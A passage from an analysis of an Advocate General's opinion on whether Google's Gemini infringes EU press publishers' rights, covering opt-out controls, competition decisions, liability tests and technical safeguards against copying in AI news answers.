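Publishers cannot opt out of the research exception in Article 3. The European Copyright Society said that the commercial use of models trained for scientific research needs further study. A research organisation might lawfully train a model on articles for which a newspaper had correctly reserved its rights, and a company might later build a product on that model. The newspaper would then have no control over this use and receive no payment for it.

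### How rightholders can check what developers used

An opt-out is of little use if nobody can tell whether a developer respected it. KIberblick reports that Szpunar refers to the AI Act for this problem, since it requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

The Commission published a template for these summaries in July 2025. Providers use it to describe their main datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content they took from each. Smaller companies may provide a shorter list. A large newspaper that found its domain on the list could ask the provider how it had treated the newspaper's opt-out.

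The summary is much less useful to a small publisher. If a developer scraped ten million domains, the list would name only one million and could easily omit a regional site like balatonkornyeke.hu. So the developer may have scraped a site even if the list doesn't name it.

Even a listed domain does not show which articles the developer copied, or whether it copied them before or after the publisher opted out. To prove infringement, the publisher would usually need the developer's crawling records. News Media Europe has proposed a presumption of use, which would make the developer produce those records or risk losing the case. Biga, however, regards such a presumption as a major barrier to data access.

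The summaries are also unlikely to help Like Company. Providers have until August 2027 to publish them for models that were on the market before August 2025, and Google has since replaced the versions of Gemini it offered in 2023 and 2024.

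## Whether publishers can refuse Google in practice

Szpunar thinks publishers can bargain effectively with chatbot providers, because a chatbot needs their articles to answer accurately about the news (point 235). Part of his argument for a fair balance depends on this. But a publisher can charge for its articles only if it can, in practice, refuse to let the provider use them.

### Schrepel's audit of the opinion

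On 16 November 2026 Schrepel published an audit of the opinion's claims about the market. He indexed 239 points and picked out those in which Szpunar, in his own voice, makes claims about subjects such as prices, licensing, bargaining, traffic or the adequacy of technical measures. He recorded the source, if any, that Szpunar gave for each claim. A second coder read the same points without seeing Schrepel's list, and the two then reconciled their lists.

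Szpunar gives no source for 18 of the 34 points on the final list. His sources for the other 16 include legal scholarship, American court rulings, studies by the European Parliament and the EU Intellectual Property Office, two press articles, and blog posts by Cloudflare and Google. He cites no competition authority, although the French, German, Spanish and British authorities and the European Commission have all examined negotiations between Google and press publishers since 2020.

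An Advocate General works mainly from the case file and does not commission market research, so unsourced claims are less surprising in an opinion than in an economics paper. A more serious criticism is that the opinion leaves out the competition authorities, even though their decisions are public and concern Google.

### What each side loses without a deal

In economics, a party's "outside option" is what it is left with if negotiations fail. A party is in a strong position if it would lose little by walking away and the other side would lose a lot. Schrepel objects that Szpunar calls publishers strong without considering either side's outside option. A publisher that blocks Google's bots may become less visible in search (point 227), whereas a chatbot that loses one publisher can base its answers on another.

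Suppose a local news site earns €1 million a year from advertising and gets 24% of its visits from Google, the same share as some Danish local outlets. Losing its place in Google Search would cost it about €240,000 a year. Suppose also that AI answers based on its articles cost it €30,000 in lost visits, and that the articles are worth €50,000 a year to Google.

If the site can refuse AI answers and stay in search, it will accept no less than €30,000 for a licence. Google will pay up to €50,000, so they can agree on a price in between. But if refusing AI answers also means leaving search, the site would lose €240,000 to save €30,000, so it would do better to let Google use its articles for free.

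Competition between publishers lowers the price further. If three other sites report the same events, Google can write similar answers without this site's articles, which may then be worth only €5,000 to Google. If the site refused, it would still lose most of the €30,000, because readers would get the news from answers based on its rivals' articles. Refusing would therefore achieve little even if it had no effect on search.

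Szpunar's claim is therefore plausible for publishers as a group, since a chatbot without any news sources could not answer questions about the news. It is doubtful for most individual publishers. An exclusive story helps only until a competitor reports the same facts. Publishers could refuse together, but competition law restricts boycotts among competitors, and any publisher that left the boycott could gain the others' readers.

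A 2014 dispute in Germany showed how valuable a place in Google's search results is. VG Media, which managed rights for many German publishers, demanded payment for the extracts that Google displayed under its links. Google said it would show little more than headlines for those publishers unless they let it use the extracts for free. Axel Springer, the publisher of *Bild*, refused for four of its websites but gave in after about two weeks, reporting that visits from Google Search had fallen by almost 40% and visits from Google News by almost 80%.

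Something similar happened in France in 2019, when it became the first member state to adopt the press publishers' right. Google announced that it would stop displaying extracts unless publishers let it show them for free, and the great majority agreed. The extracts in both disputes brought publishers readers, so publishers may have had more to lose by refusing than they would with a chatbot. The disputes still show that a legal right to refuse can have very little effect against a company that controls access to readers.

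Szpunar's claim is more convincing for companies that do not run a dominant search engine. A newspaper can block OpenAI's bots without affecting its place in Google Search, and OpenAI has paid several large publishers for licences.

### What Google's controls stop

Google offers several controls, but no single one covers all its uses of an article. The table also includes the new robots.txt signal that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect.

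| Control | What it stops | What it leaves out or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt block on Google's main crawler | Google fetching the pages, whether for search or AI | The site loses much of its visibility in search |
| Google-Extended | Training of future Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini chatbot | Does not stop AI Overviews or AI Mode from using the pages |
| Snippet controls | Display of the chosen text in search results, and its direct use in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Ordinary search listings become less informative |
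| Search generative AI control | Links to the site and grounding from it in AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Google Discover, a feed of recommended content | Does not stop training; the site gets no visits from these features |
| Shared robots.txt signal | Training by companies that respect it | Does not stop grounding |

Google-Extended weakens Schrepel's argument for the Gemini chatbot. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reports that the setting covers grounding in Gemini as well as training. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation* reports Google's clarification that the setting does not affect a site's inclusion in search or its ranking. A publisher can therefore now keep its articles out of Gemini's answers without leaving Google Search.

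Like Company lacked this option for at least part of the period its claim covers, because Google introduced it partway through. Google initially presented it as a choice about whether to help improve Bard, which did not clearly include grounding.

Publishers had no separate control for AI answers within Google Search until much later. Singh and Morton (2025) argued in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* that Google was acting anticompetitively by including content in its search index only if it could also use that content for AI. Publishers could use the snippet controls, but doing so also made their listings in ordinary results poorer.

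Google began testing the Search generative AI control with some website owners in the UK on 3 June 2026, and said it would later extend the control worldwide. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google promised not to use a publisher's choice as a ranking signal in the rest of search. Sites are included by default, so a small publisher that never hears of the control will remain in AI answers.

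The new control formally separates search from AI answers, but publishers still have good reasons not to use it. Google warns on its help page, *Search generative AI control*, that content from other sites will remain available in the AI features and may resemble the excluded site's content. An AI answer can therefore still appear above the publisher's link and satisfy the reader. The publisher would lose its links in the answer without regaining the readers it diverts.

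Google says AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion. PPC Land cites a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which AI Overviews reduced clicks to publishers by 39.8%. A publisher that opts out alone should still expect much of that loss.

Opting out may also affect whether publishers appear in Top Stories, a selection of news articles that Google sometimes shows inside an AI Overview. One analyst thinks publishers who opt out will probably disappear from Top Stories when it appears in an Overview, according to Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI search features means now*. Google has not confirmed this.

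The shared signal, which KIberblick reported on in November 2026, covers only training, so it does not help with any of this. Its main advantage over Google-Extended is that one instruction can reach several companies.

### What the French, German and Spanish authorities did

In April 2020 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found that Google's conduct in the 2019 dispute over free extracts was likely to be an abuse of a dominant position. It ordered Google to negotiate with publishers in good faith. For the 32 press titles in the authority's data, search engines, mainly Google, supplied between 26% and 90% of the traffic that came from other services. The authority fined Google in 2021 for breaching the order and accepted binding commitments from it in 2022.

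In March 2024 it fined Google another €250 million for breaching those commitments, partly because of Bard, as Gemini was then called. Google had used publishers' content to train Bard without telling them. Until it introduced Google-Extended, it had also given them no technical way to refuse Bard the use of their content without affecting how that content was displayed in other Google services. Google agreed not to contest the facts.

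This decision is the most relevant to Szpunar's claim because it concerns the same chatbot and part of the same period as Like Company's lawsuit. It dealt with promises Google had made to French publishers, so Like Company cannot rely on them. But Google-Extended was new everywhere, so Hungarian publishers presumably lacked the same means of refusing before its launch. The French authority did not decide whether the press publishers' right covers the use of articles in an AI service.

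The German authority, the Bundeskartellamt, was less helpful to publishers. In 2015 it declined to open formal proceedings over Google's treatment of VG Media's members, partly because, in its view, even a dominant company need not take a considerable risk of liability for damages when the law is unclear. It later examined Google News Showcase, Google's programme for paying publishers for content. Google dropped its plan to put Showcase content in general search results and changed its contracts so that participating publishers could still assert their press publishers' right. The authority closed the case in December 2022 without finding an abuse.

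In March 2023 the Spanish authority, the CNMC, opened a case into whether Google had imposed unfair terms on press publishers and news agencies. Opening a case shows only that the authority had grounds for suspicion.

Schrepel concludes that no competition authority has confirmed Szpunar's assumption that publishers can bargain. The lack of such a finding is only limited evidence that they cannot, because authorities mostly investigate complaints from publishers who say they lack bargaining power, and have little reason to announce that a publisher has it. The French findings are better evidence because they describe how Google used its control over search.

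### The UK's rules for Google

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator, has gone furthest in separating search from AI. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA impose rules on how Google behaves. The CMA stresses that this status does not imply that Google has acted anticompetitively.

Its decision of 3 June 2026, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), requires Google to do the following:

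- let publishers withhold content collected for search from training and grounding, both in search and in other services such as Gemini;
- not rank or display publishers less favourably in ordinary results because they refuse;
- explain how it uses their content and give them data on how users engage with it in AI search features;
- attribute content clearly and accurately in those features, with a clear way for users to reach the source.

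Most of these rules came into force on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers exclude individual pages from grounding in search. A newspaper could then withhold its investigations, for instance, but leave its recipes and sports results in AI answers.

The rules also protect publishers outside the UK, but only for answers Google shows to users in the UK. They would help Like Company very little, since few people in the UK are likely to ask about Lake Balaton in Hungarian. The CMA also forbids Google to retaliate against a publisher in other countries, for example by lowering its ranking there.

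The rules do not require Google to remove content it has already used to train its models, and Google may still obtain withheld articles from open-source datasets, which the CMA considers available to everyone. Publishers had also asked the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler themselves. The CMA thought separate crawlers would be about as effective as better controls but would cost more, and Google called them an extreme remedy.

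Commentators disagree about how much the rules strengthen publishers. AEI's *Google Opt-Outs* argues that they improve publishers' negotiating position, because publishers can now refuse AI Overviews and remain in ordinary search. The Sling, a website on competition policy, argues that data about how Google uses an article leaves a publisher's bargaining position unchanged. Each is right about the part of the rules it discusses. The ability to refuse matters more than the data, but a publisher could use the data to judge whether refusing is worth the loss of visits.

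The CMA says its rules will help to address a "bargaining power imbalance" between Google and publishers. It also acknowledges publishers' concern that AI Overviews may be too prominent for them to refuse. If necessary, it will bring forward work on further measures to ensure a "fair exchange of value", which suggests that it does not yet consider publishers' position strong.

### The European Commission's investigation

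The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google on 9 December 2025, almost eleven months before Szpunar published his opinion. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025), the Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and creators, or puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage by giving itself privileged access to their content.

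Capital Brief's *EU probes Google over AI overviews, YouTube content use* reported that one of the Commission's main concerns is whether publishers can refuse to let Google use their articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The investigation overlaps with Like Company's lawsuit, and Schrepel describes them as being about the same conduct. However, the lawsuit concerns the Gemini chatbot, for which publishers now have a separate control.

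In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire to test whether Google's new control gives them a real choice. It asked whether they planned to use the control and what would persuade them to, with answers due by 28 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, wrote that the Commission also asked about Google's decision in May to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single experience. If readers spend more of their time in the combined experience, publishers have more to lose by opting out.

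If few publishers used the control, it would be hard to tell why. They might benefit from AI answers, they might lose too much by disappearing from them, or they might never have heard of the control. The Commission would learn more by asking publishers what they expect to lose, and by comparing traffic to sites that opt out with traffic to similar sites that do not.

In the most recent public step, five French publisher organisations announced a complaint to the Commission on 29 October 2026 about the introduction of AI Overviews and AI Mode in France. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that the organisations have not published the complaint and that their statement contains no traffic figures. The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue or make it change its practices, but has not yet found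 any infringement.

### Italy's fair-compensation scheme

Member states can also strengthen publishers' position by regulating the negotiations. In Italy, the communications regulator, AGCOM, determines fair compensation when a publisher and an online service cannot agree. Its rules allow up to 70% of the advertising revenue the service earns from using the publications, after deducting what the publisher earns from visitors the service sends it.

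This formula would suit publishers in one respect, because the operator of a chatbot that sends them few visitors would have little to deduct. But it starts from advertising revenue, and a chatbot's revenue may come from subscriptions instead. Italy would probably need a different formula for a service like Gemini.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, challenged the scheme. On 12 May 2026, the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice held in *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-797/23) that such a scheme can be compatible with EU law. *Italian transposition of press publishers’ right may be compatible with EU law* (Rosati, 2026), an analysis for The IPKat, highlights two limits.

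The Court held that member states cannot replace the press publishers' right with a right to compensation, because publishers must still be able to prohibit a use. It also held that a service owes publishers nothing if it neither uses nor intends to use their publications. Such a service also does not have to supply data or maintain publishers' visibility during negotiations. The Italian court must now decide whether it can interpret Italian law within these limits.

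Rosati considers it wrong to describe the judgment simply as a victory for the media over large technology companies. The second limit leaves platforms free to stop using news. When Spain introduced a fee in 2014 that publishers could not waive, Google closed Google News there and did not reopen it until 2022. A chatbot provider would find it harder to do without news entirely, but it could still avoid the more expensive publishers.

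Szpunar regards grounding AI answers as an online use, though he thinks a chatbot may report facts from an open page without permission. A publisher could therefore argue that Google must at least negotiate and disclose data about grounding. Google could reply that national authorities may impose these duties only for uses the publisher is entitled to prohibit. Google's argument seems stronger, because the Court allowed such duties as a way to make the publisher's right effective, but the judgment was not about chatbots.

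Szpunar took a different view of publishers' strength in his July 2025 opinion in the Meta case. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarised that opinion as describing a market with "a strong imbalance between platforms and publishers". He said that merely letting publishers oppose unpaid uses could have hurt them more than the platforms. Sixteen months later, he wrote that chatbots' need for news made publishers strong.

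The two views are compatible if chatbots need news more than social networks do. That may be true of chatbots in general, but Google also has a dominant search engine. Szpunar's earlier point that refusal hurts publishers more is also very close to Schrepel's argument about outside options.

### Tariffs and compulsory licences

Szpunar accepts that a tariff, or standard price, may be preferable to individual licences where negotiation is expensive (point 151). Davies and Cohen went further in a response to the CMA, arguing that an opt-out would not work and proposing mandatory licensing, because the imbalance between Google and publishers had undermined the EU's press publishers' right.

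Under the Meta judgment, a member state such as Hungary could help Like Company obtain a standard payment, but could not take away its right to refuse. Rosati concludes that proposals to let AI developers train without consent in return for payment have no legal foundation. That conclusion is too broad if it covers proposals for new EU legislation. EU law already has exceptions, such as the one for private copying, under which rightholders receive compensation but cannot refuse, and the EU legislature could create another.

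A tariff's value to publishers would depend mainly on the price and which uses it covered. If it applied only to answers that copy an article's form of expression, Google could avoid paying by limiting Gemini's answers to the facts.

### Why Szpunar may have left market power aside

Szpunar had good reasons not to decide whether Google is too powerful. The Hungarian court asked only about copyright law. An inquiry into market dominance would also have been impractical, because the evidence can fill thousands of pages and the companies involved need a chance to challenge it. The Commission can demand documents, question publishers and design a remedy, but judges interpreting Article 15 are poorly placed to do so.

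Article 15 also applies to every chatbot provider. Interpreting it to counter Google's power over search would therefore bind a startup that has no such power and that publishers can block without risk. Competition law, by contrast, can impose duties on Google alone, as the CMA did when it required Google to offer controls. The CMA described that requirement as independent of copyright policy.

This explains why Szpunar did not apply competition law, but it does not justify his statement that publishers are in a strong position. He could have written that their position depends on what happens to publishers who refuse, and left that question to the competition authorities. The judges can adopt his proposed ruling without point 235, because the freedom to report facts comes from recital 57 and does not depend on publishers' bargaining power. But the judges would then need another reason to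 think the result fair to publishers.

Competition authorities would benefit from a clear judgment on copyright. The Bundeskartellamt's reasoning in 2015 shows that uncertainty about publishers' rights can make it harder to act against a dominant company. But several authorities have already used competition law to require opt-outs while the copyright questions remain open, as ICLE, an American law and economics centre, points out. Authorities may even be able to deal with answers that contain only facts, because a dominant company can impose unfair terms on publishers without infringing their rights.

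## What providers of AI answers would be liable for and have to change

A publisher that finds its article copied in a chatbot's answer must still show that the provider is responsible, because a user's question started the process. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar considers the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. KIberblick describes these measures as the precautions one can expect from a careful operator.

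### The platform rulings behind the rule

The wording closely follows *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), in which the Court of Justice decided two German disputes together. In one, the music producer Frank Peterson had sued YouTube and Google over recordings by the singer Sarah Brightman that users had uploaded. In the other, the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando over medical textbooks on its file-hosting service, Uploaded.

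The Court held that a platform does not communicate a work to the public merely by hosting it. The platform must contribute more than that, for example in one of these ways:

- It knows that a particular upload is illegal and does not promptly remove or block it.
- It knows, or ought to know, that users generally share protected works illegally, and it does not take the technical measures that a reasonably diligent operator would take to counter this credibly and effectively.
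- It helps to select the illegal content, provides tools meant for illegal sharing, or knowingly promotes such sharing. A financial model that encourages illegal uploads can be evidence of this.

The Court noted in YouTube's favour that the platform had a reporting button and software that recognises protected material, but left the final decision to the German court. Szpunar treats Google similarly in this case.

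Publishers can object that a chatbot is not much like a platform such as YouTube, where users choose and upload the videos. When Gemini answers a question about the news, Google's software chooses the article, puts it in the prompt and writes the answer. Also, the 2021 ruling was about communication to the public, whereas a company that makes a copy itself normally infringes the reproduction right even if it took care not to.

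The best defence of Szpunar's rule is that a provider cannot foresee every answer, and that some users will try hard to make a chatbot repeat an article. A provider that has made this difficult deserves some protection. The defence is weaker if someone asks what happened at the town council and the chatbot retells the local paper's report, because the provider's system caused the copying without being misused.

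### Why a prompt does not make the user responsible

*VCAST* (2017), an earlier case on which Szpunar also advised, helps explain why the user's request is not decisive. VCAST let customers record Italian television programmes in the cloud. The customer chose the programme, but VCAST picked up the broadcast and recorded it. The Court held that VCAST could not rely on the exception for private copying, because it also gave customers access to the programmes and needed the rightholders' permission for that. A chatbot user chooses even less than a VCAST customer did, since the software usually decides which article to use.

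The user plays a larger part if they paste an article into the chatbot and ask for a shorter version, because the provider then works on text the user supplied, much as a word processor does. A prompt designed to defeat the chatbot's safeguards is also a reason to hold the provider less responsible. The dolphin prompt only asked for a summary, without supplying the article or trying to defeat any safeguards.

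Google could also try to rely on the EU's exemption for hosting services, which protects companies that store information supplied by their users. In November 2025, Szpunar considered an earlier version of this exemption in a case about gambling advertisements and a partnership agreement between Google and one of its users. The exemption fits a chatbot poorly because the provider's system, not the user, supplies the answer.

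A German court has already rejected a similar attempt to treat AI answers as other people's statements. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims in AI Overviews that linked publishers to dubious business practices. According to London Freelance's *Google is liable as publisher of 'AI' output*, the court found that Google had adopted the claims as its own. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that Google also could not rely on the argument that users can check an answer for themselves, and quotes the court's description of the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

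That ruling was subject to appeal, according to Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, and it concerned false statements rather than copying. It does not bind the Court of Justice. But if Google is the author of a false summary, it will find it harder to argue that the user is the author of a summary that copies a publisher's text.

### The business model and Google's safeguards

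Szpunar probably means that the infringing part of the use must be "inherent" in the provider's business model. A service that promised its users full retellings of paywalled articles would clearly meet this test. If fetching articles were enough, every provider would be responsible for every infringement, because almost any chatbot that answers questions about the news has to fetch them. Safeguards would then never matter, yet Szpunar counts Google's in its favour.

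According to Schrepel, Szpunar writes at point 238 that Google "seems" to have put appropriate measures in place. This is guidance, not a finding of fact. The Hungarian court will have to establish what Google was doing between June 2023 and May 2024, and Gemini's current safeguards are little evidence of that. Google-Extended, which was introduced partway through that period, let publishers object to the use of their articles but did not stop Gemini from copying the articles of those that had not objected.

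Google conceded at the hearing that some answers may match existing text. This should not decide the issue, because a measure can be effective without being perfect. YouTube's recognition software, for example, also misses some uploads.

### Five cases

The results below would follow if the Court adopted Szpunar's proposal in full. They apply when the article is recent, its publisher is established in the EU, and the provider offers its service to people there.

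#### An open website and an answer that contains only facts

If a chatbot reads a free website with no technical barrier and reports only the facts, its provider does not infringe the press publishers' right. The provider therefore does not have to show that it took any precautions.

The main uncertainty is whether the provider would be liable for the copies used to produce the answer, especially if it keeps the full article and reuses it. The result could also change if the website is open to people but blocks bots.

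#### An open website and a close retelling

A retelling close enough to meet Szpunar's test is a reproduction, and a chatbot that systematically gives such answers also makes the article available to the public. In both cases, the provider is liable if it lacks adequate safeguards.

The case is harder when a provider has good safeguards but its service occasionally retells an article closely. Under Szpunar's rule, the provider would not be responsible. The user would not be liable either, because Article 15 applies only to online services. The publisher would then have nobody to sue under Article 15 for the reproduction of its article. Szpunar may consider this an acceptable consequence of a rule that encourages prevention, but the rule makes the adequacy of the safeguards the most important issue in many lawsuits.

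#### A paywalled article and an answer that contains only facts

If a provider's bot gets past a newspaper's paywall, the provider probably infringes the reproduction right because the access was unlawful, even if the chatbot tells its user only the main facts. The provider could hardly argue that it had taken suitable measures against its own bot.

A provider might have a better defence if another company had bypassed the paywall and sold it the text. A careful provider would presumably ask where its supplier got the articles, but Szpunar's rule does not specify how much checking is enough. Another difficult case is a browser assistant that reads the article through the user's own subscription. Nobody has bypassed the paywall, but the newspaper's terms may forbid automated reading.

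Damages could be small even if the newspaper won. A single answer reporting two facts may have cost the paper nothing, so the court might base compensation on what a licence would have cost.

#### A licensed archive

In December 2023, the German publisher Axel Springer agreed to let OpenAI's ChatGPT summarise selected articles from its publications, including some behind paywalls, with links to the originals. An answer that stays within such a licence does not infringe the publisher's right, however closely it follows the article.

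Most of the uncertainty is in the contract. A licence to summarise articles may not cover training, and it may end while the provider still holds copies. A publisher can license only the rights it has, and a newspaper may have had permission to publish the photographs, agency reports and freelance articles in its archive but not to pass them on to an AI company.

If a newspaper published a news agency's report under a non-exclusive licence, Article 15 does not let the newspaper stop others who have permission to use that report from doing so. A chatbot company with a licence from the agency could therefore use the same text without paying each newspaper that printed it.

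#### A company's internal news tool

KIberblick advises companies that build tools to search the web and summarise news, for customers or internal use, to follow the same principles as providers of public chatbots. This would include, for example, a manufacturer whose tool searches the web each morning and summarises news about its competitors for 40 employees.

This is sensible advice, but Article 15 may not apply to the manufacturer. It restricts only information society service providers, which normally offer a service for payment. A company that gives its own staff a free tool is probably not such a provider. If it buys the tool from a supplier such as Microsoft, the supplier is a provider, and the publisher could sue that supplier.

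Copyright is a greater risk for the manufacturer because it applies to everyone. In litigation over the media monitoring service Meltwater, the English courts held that its business customers needed their own licence to receive its reports by email. Emailing a close retelling to 40 inboxes could also require a licence, although emailing a list of facts would not.

### Measures that would plausibly count

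Szpunar does not say which measures are appropriate, as KIberblick notes, so any list is an inference from his tests. KIberblick suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages, and comparing each answer with the original.

Instructing the model is easy but unreliable, because it may not follow the instructions. A fixed word limit can allow too much copying from short news articles. The invented report about the Nádfok ferry, used earlier to illustrate the recognisability test, is 74 words long, so a chatbot allowed to copy up to 60 words could reproduce about four fifths of it. A limit relative to the article's length would work better for short news.

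#### Comparing answers with their sources

Software can compare a draft answer with the fetched article before the user sees the answer. A simple method is to count how many of the answer's five-word sequences also appear in the article. The table applies this method to the three sample answers about the ferry, ignoring punctuation and capitalization.

| Answer | Five-word sequences also in the report | Likely result under Szpunar's test |
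|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 2 of 18 (11%) | Does not infringe |
| Close paraphrase | 6 of 64 (9%) | Probably infringes |
| Nearly verbatim | 44 of 63 (70%) | Infringes |

The method easily catches the nearly verbatim answer, but scores the close paraphrase slightly lower than the lawful answer. Both low scores come partly from the phrase "lost 14 million forints last year", which any report of the loss might use. A provider that relied only on this method would be guarding against copied wording but not against the paraphrases that Szpunar thinks can infringe.

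Comparing meaning instead of words does not solve the problem, because an accurate summary should mean the same as the article. The software would need to look for distinctive features of how the article tells the story, such as the goat, the comparison with the library, and the bell at the end. A second language model could do this, but it would be slower and would make mistakes.

Providers could also use two models. One extracts a plain list of facts from the article, and the other writes the answer from that list without access to the article, so it cannot copy phrases that are not in the list. It can still copy the reporter's selection and order of facts if the list preserves them, so the first model should leave out details that do not help to answer the question.

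#### Blocks, records and complaints

A provider can control its bots more easily than its answers. It can make the bots identify themselves, stop at logins and paywalls, and obey blocks on scraping. It can also record which page the software fetched, how it got access, what text it passed to the model and what the user received. Without these records, the provider would struggle to show that an answer contained only facts or that a page had no barrier.

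Complete records would contain millions of people's questions, some very private. A provider could instead keep similarity scores for all answers and the full text of a random sample, with users' details removed.

Regular testing would show whether the safeguards work. If a provider checked 3,000 randomly chosen news answers and found no close retelling, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. At that rate, a service that answers ten million news questions a day could still produce up to 10,000 close retellings daily. A court might consider the safeguards effective because 99.9% of answers passed, or inadequate because so many did not. The first view seems closer to the ruling on platforms, which requires diligence rather than perfection, as long as the provider keeps trying to reduce the number.

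A complaints procedure would probably matter too. In *YouTube and Cyando*, a platform that learned of a specific illegal upload had to act promptly. A chatbot has no upload to delete, but its provider can stop using an article or correct the prompt pattern that leads to copying. If a publisher keeps reporting the same problem and nothing changes, the provider will struggle to argue that its measures are credible.

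#### Copying and accuracy

Published tests of AI news answers have focused on errors. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The companies have since replaced the versions tested, and the study did not measure how closely the answers followed their sources' wording.

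The small test on the TechnoLlama blog is closer to the legal issue, but a few summaries of one article cannot show how often a chatbot copies. It would be more useful to ask chatbots ordinary questions about many articles and have readers judge whether each answer recognisably retells the article and replaces it.

The need for accuracy also limits how far providers can reword articles to avoid copying, because more rewording gives a model more chances to change the meaning. Replacing "the council says the ferry lost money" with "the ferry lost money because of the council" removes some of the original wording but creates a false accusation. Google could then avoid a claim by the newspaper but face one from the council, as the Munich ruling on AI Overviews suggests. Providers therefore need to test for errors and copying together.

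### Other services the judgment would affect

Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025) expected the case to set the legal framework for AI and press publishers' rights throughout the EU. Even if the Court does not rule on training, its interpretation of Article 15 will apply to any online service that fetches European news articles and writes answers from them. A preliminary ruling normally also applies to events before the judgment, so publishers could bring claims over older answers if national time limits allow.

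In principle, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode are as exposed to liability as Gemini. An Overview is often only a few sentences long, which leaves less room to retell a feature article but enough to replace a short local report. AI Mode gives longer answers and lets users ask follow-up questions, so a user could get most of an article over several answers.

ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot also search the web to answer questions about the news. OpenAI's licences protect it only against claims from the publishers that signed them. Microsoft would be the service provider whether members of the public or company employees use Copilot.

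Perplexity may be the provider most exposed to the "business model" part of Szpunar's rule, since answering questions from web pages has been its main product from the start. In an American lawsuit filed in October 2024, the publishers of *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* pointed out that Perplexity had encouraged users to "skip the links". A European publisher could use that slogan as evidence that replacing articles was part of the business. In August 2025, the internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its bots to get round websites' blocks, which Perplexity disputed. If the accusation were true, some of Perplexity's answers could fall under Szpunar's rule on unlawful access, even if they contained only facts.

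A judgment against Google could force it to pay fees for news content, according to Kitson. Google could also respond by keeping Gemini's answers to the facts, using fewer articles from publishers that complain, or showing an extract and a link where a close retelling would be risky.

### What the right does not reach, and how copyright could go further

The press publishers' right protects only publishers established in the EU, as Rijo notes. *The New York Times* and the BBC therefore cannot normally rely on it, even when Gemini retells their articles to someone in Budapest.

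The right also lasts only two years, counted from 1 January of the year after publication. An article published in early January is therefore protected for almost three years, and one published in late December for about two. In December 2026, the right covers articles first published in 2024 or later, and those from 2024 lose protection at the end of the month. A chatbot provider could copy an older article in full without infringing this right.

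Copyright could fill many of these gaps, because it is not limited to EU publishers, recent articles or online services. National copyright laws also give authors rights over translations and adaptations, so an author could object to a chatbot's English version of a Hungarian article without having to show that translation is a form of reproduction.

An author might also face an easier test than a publisher for the answer itself, because *Mio and konektra* requires the answer to reproduce recognisable creative elements but not to substitute for the article. A chatbot that copied the creative opening paragraph of a long investigation might therefore infringe the journalist's copyright without infringing the publisher's right under Szpunar's test.

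The journalist would have to show that the paragraph was original, which could be difficult for a plain report of a road closure. If the journalist had transferred the copyright to the newspaper, the newspaper could sue under both rights, as Like Company might have done if it owned the copyright in its articles.

### Other lawsuits over AI answers

Like Company's case is the leading European one on whether grounded answers copy the press. In the Munich case, but not in Like Company's, the publishers complained that grounded answers contained false claims about them. RTI and Medusa Film, two companies in the Berlusconi family's media group, sued Perplexity in Rome in late 2025, mainly over the use of their films and television programmes for training. *GEMA v OpenAI* concerns lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised, not pages it had retrieved.

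American publishers have sued more often over answers based on retrieved articles. Besides the case against Perplexity, Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. American judges apply different law, including fair use, but European publishers could use any evidence these cases make public about how the systems fetch and rewrite articles.

### What the Hungarian court does next

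After the judgment, the Budapest Regional Court will resume the case. If the judges follow Szpunar, the Hungarian court will have to work through several issues:

1. Did Like Company have editorial control over its portals, so that its articles count as press publications?
2. Which of its articles did Gemini fetch between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024?
3. Did Google's software bypass an effective technical barrier to reach any of them?
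4. Did any answer recognisably reuse an article's form of expression to the extent that readers no longer needed the original?
5. If so, did this happen systematically in answers to questions about the article?
6. Was such use inherent in Google's business model, or did Google lack adequate safeguards at the time?

Like Company could lose at the first step, and it would probably lose at the fourth unless it has better examples than the dolphin answer. Google would also win if the court found that some answers were infringing but considered Google's safeguards adequate.

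Under the 2004 EU directive on the enforcement of intellectual property rights, a party that has presented reasonably available evidence can ask the court to make its opponent produce specific evidence that the opponent controls. Like Company could ask for records of which pages Gemini fetched and the answers it gave users about them. The dolphin answer alone may not justify a broad request, and Google can produce only the records it has kept.

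If Like Company wins, the court could award damages based on the company's actual losses or on what a licence would have cost. Its losses may be small. Suppose the company earns €5 in advertising for every thousand page views. If 100,000 people had read a Gemini answer instead of one of its articles, it would have lost €500. A licence fee might be higher, but so far publishers have earned little from the press publishers' right.

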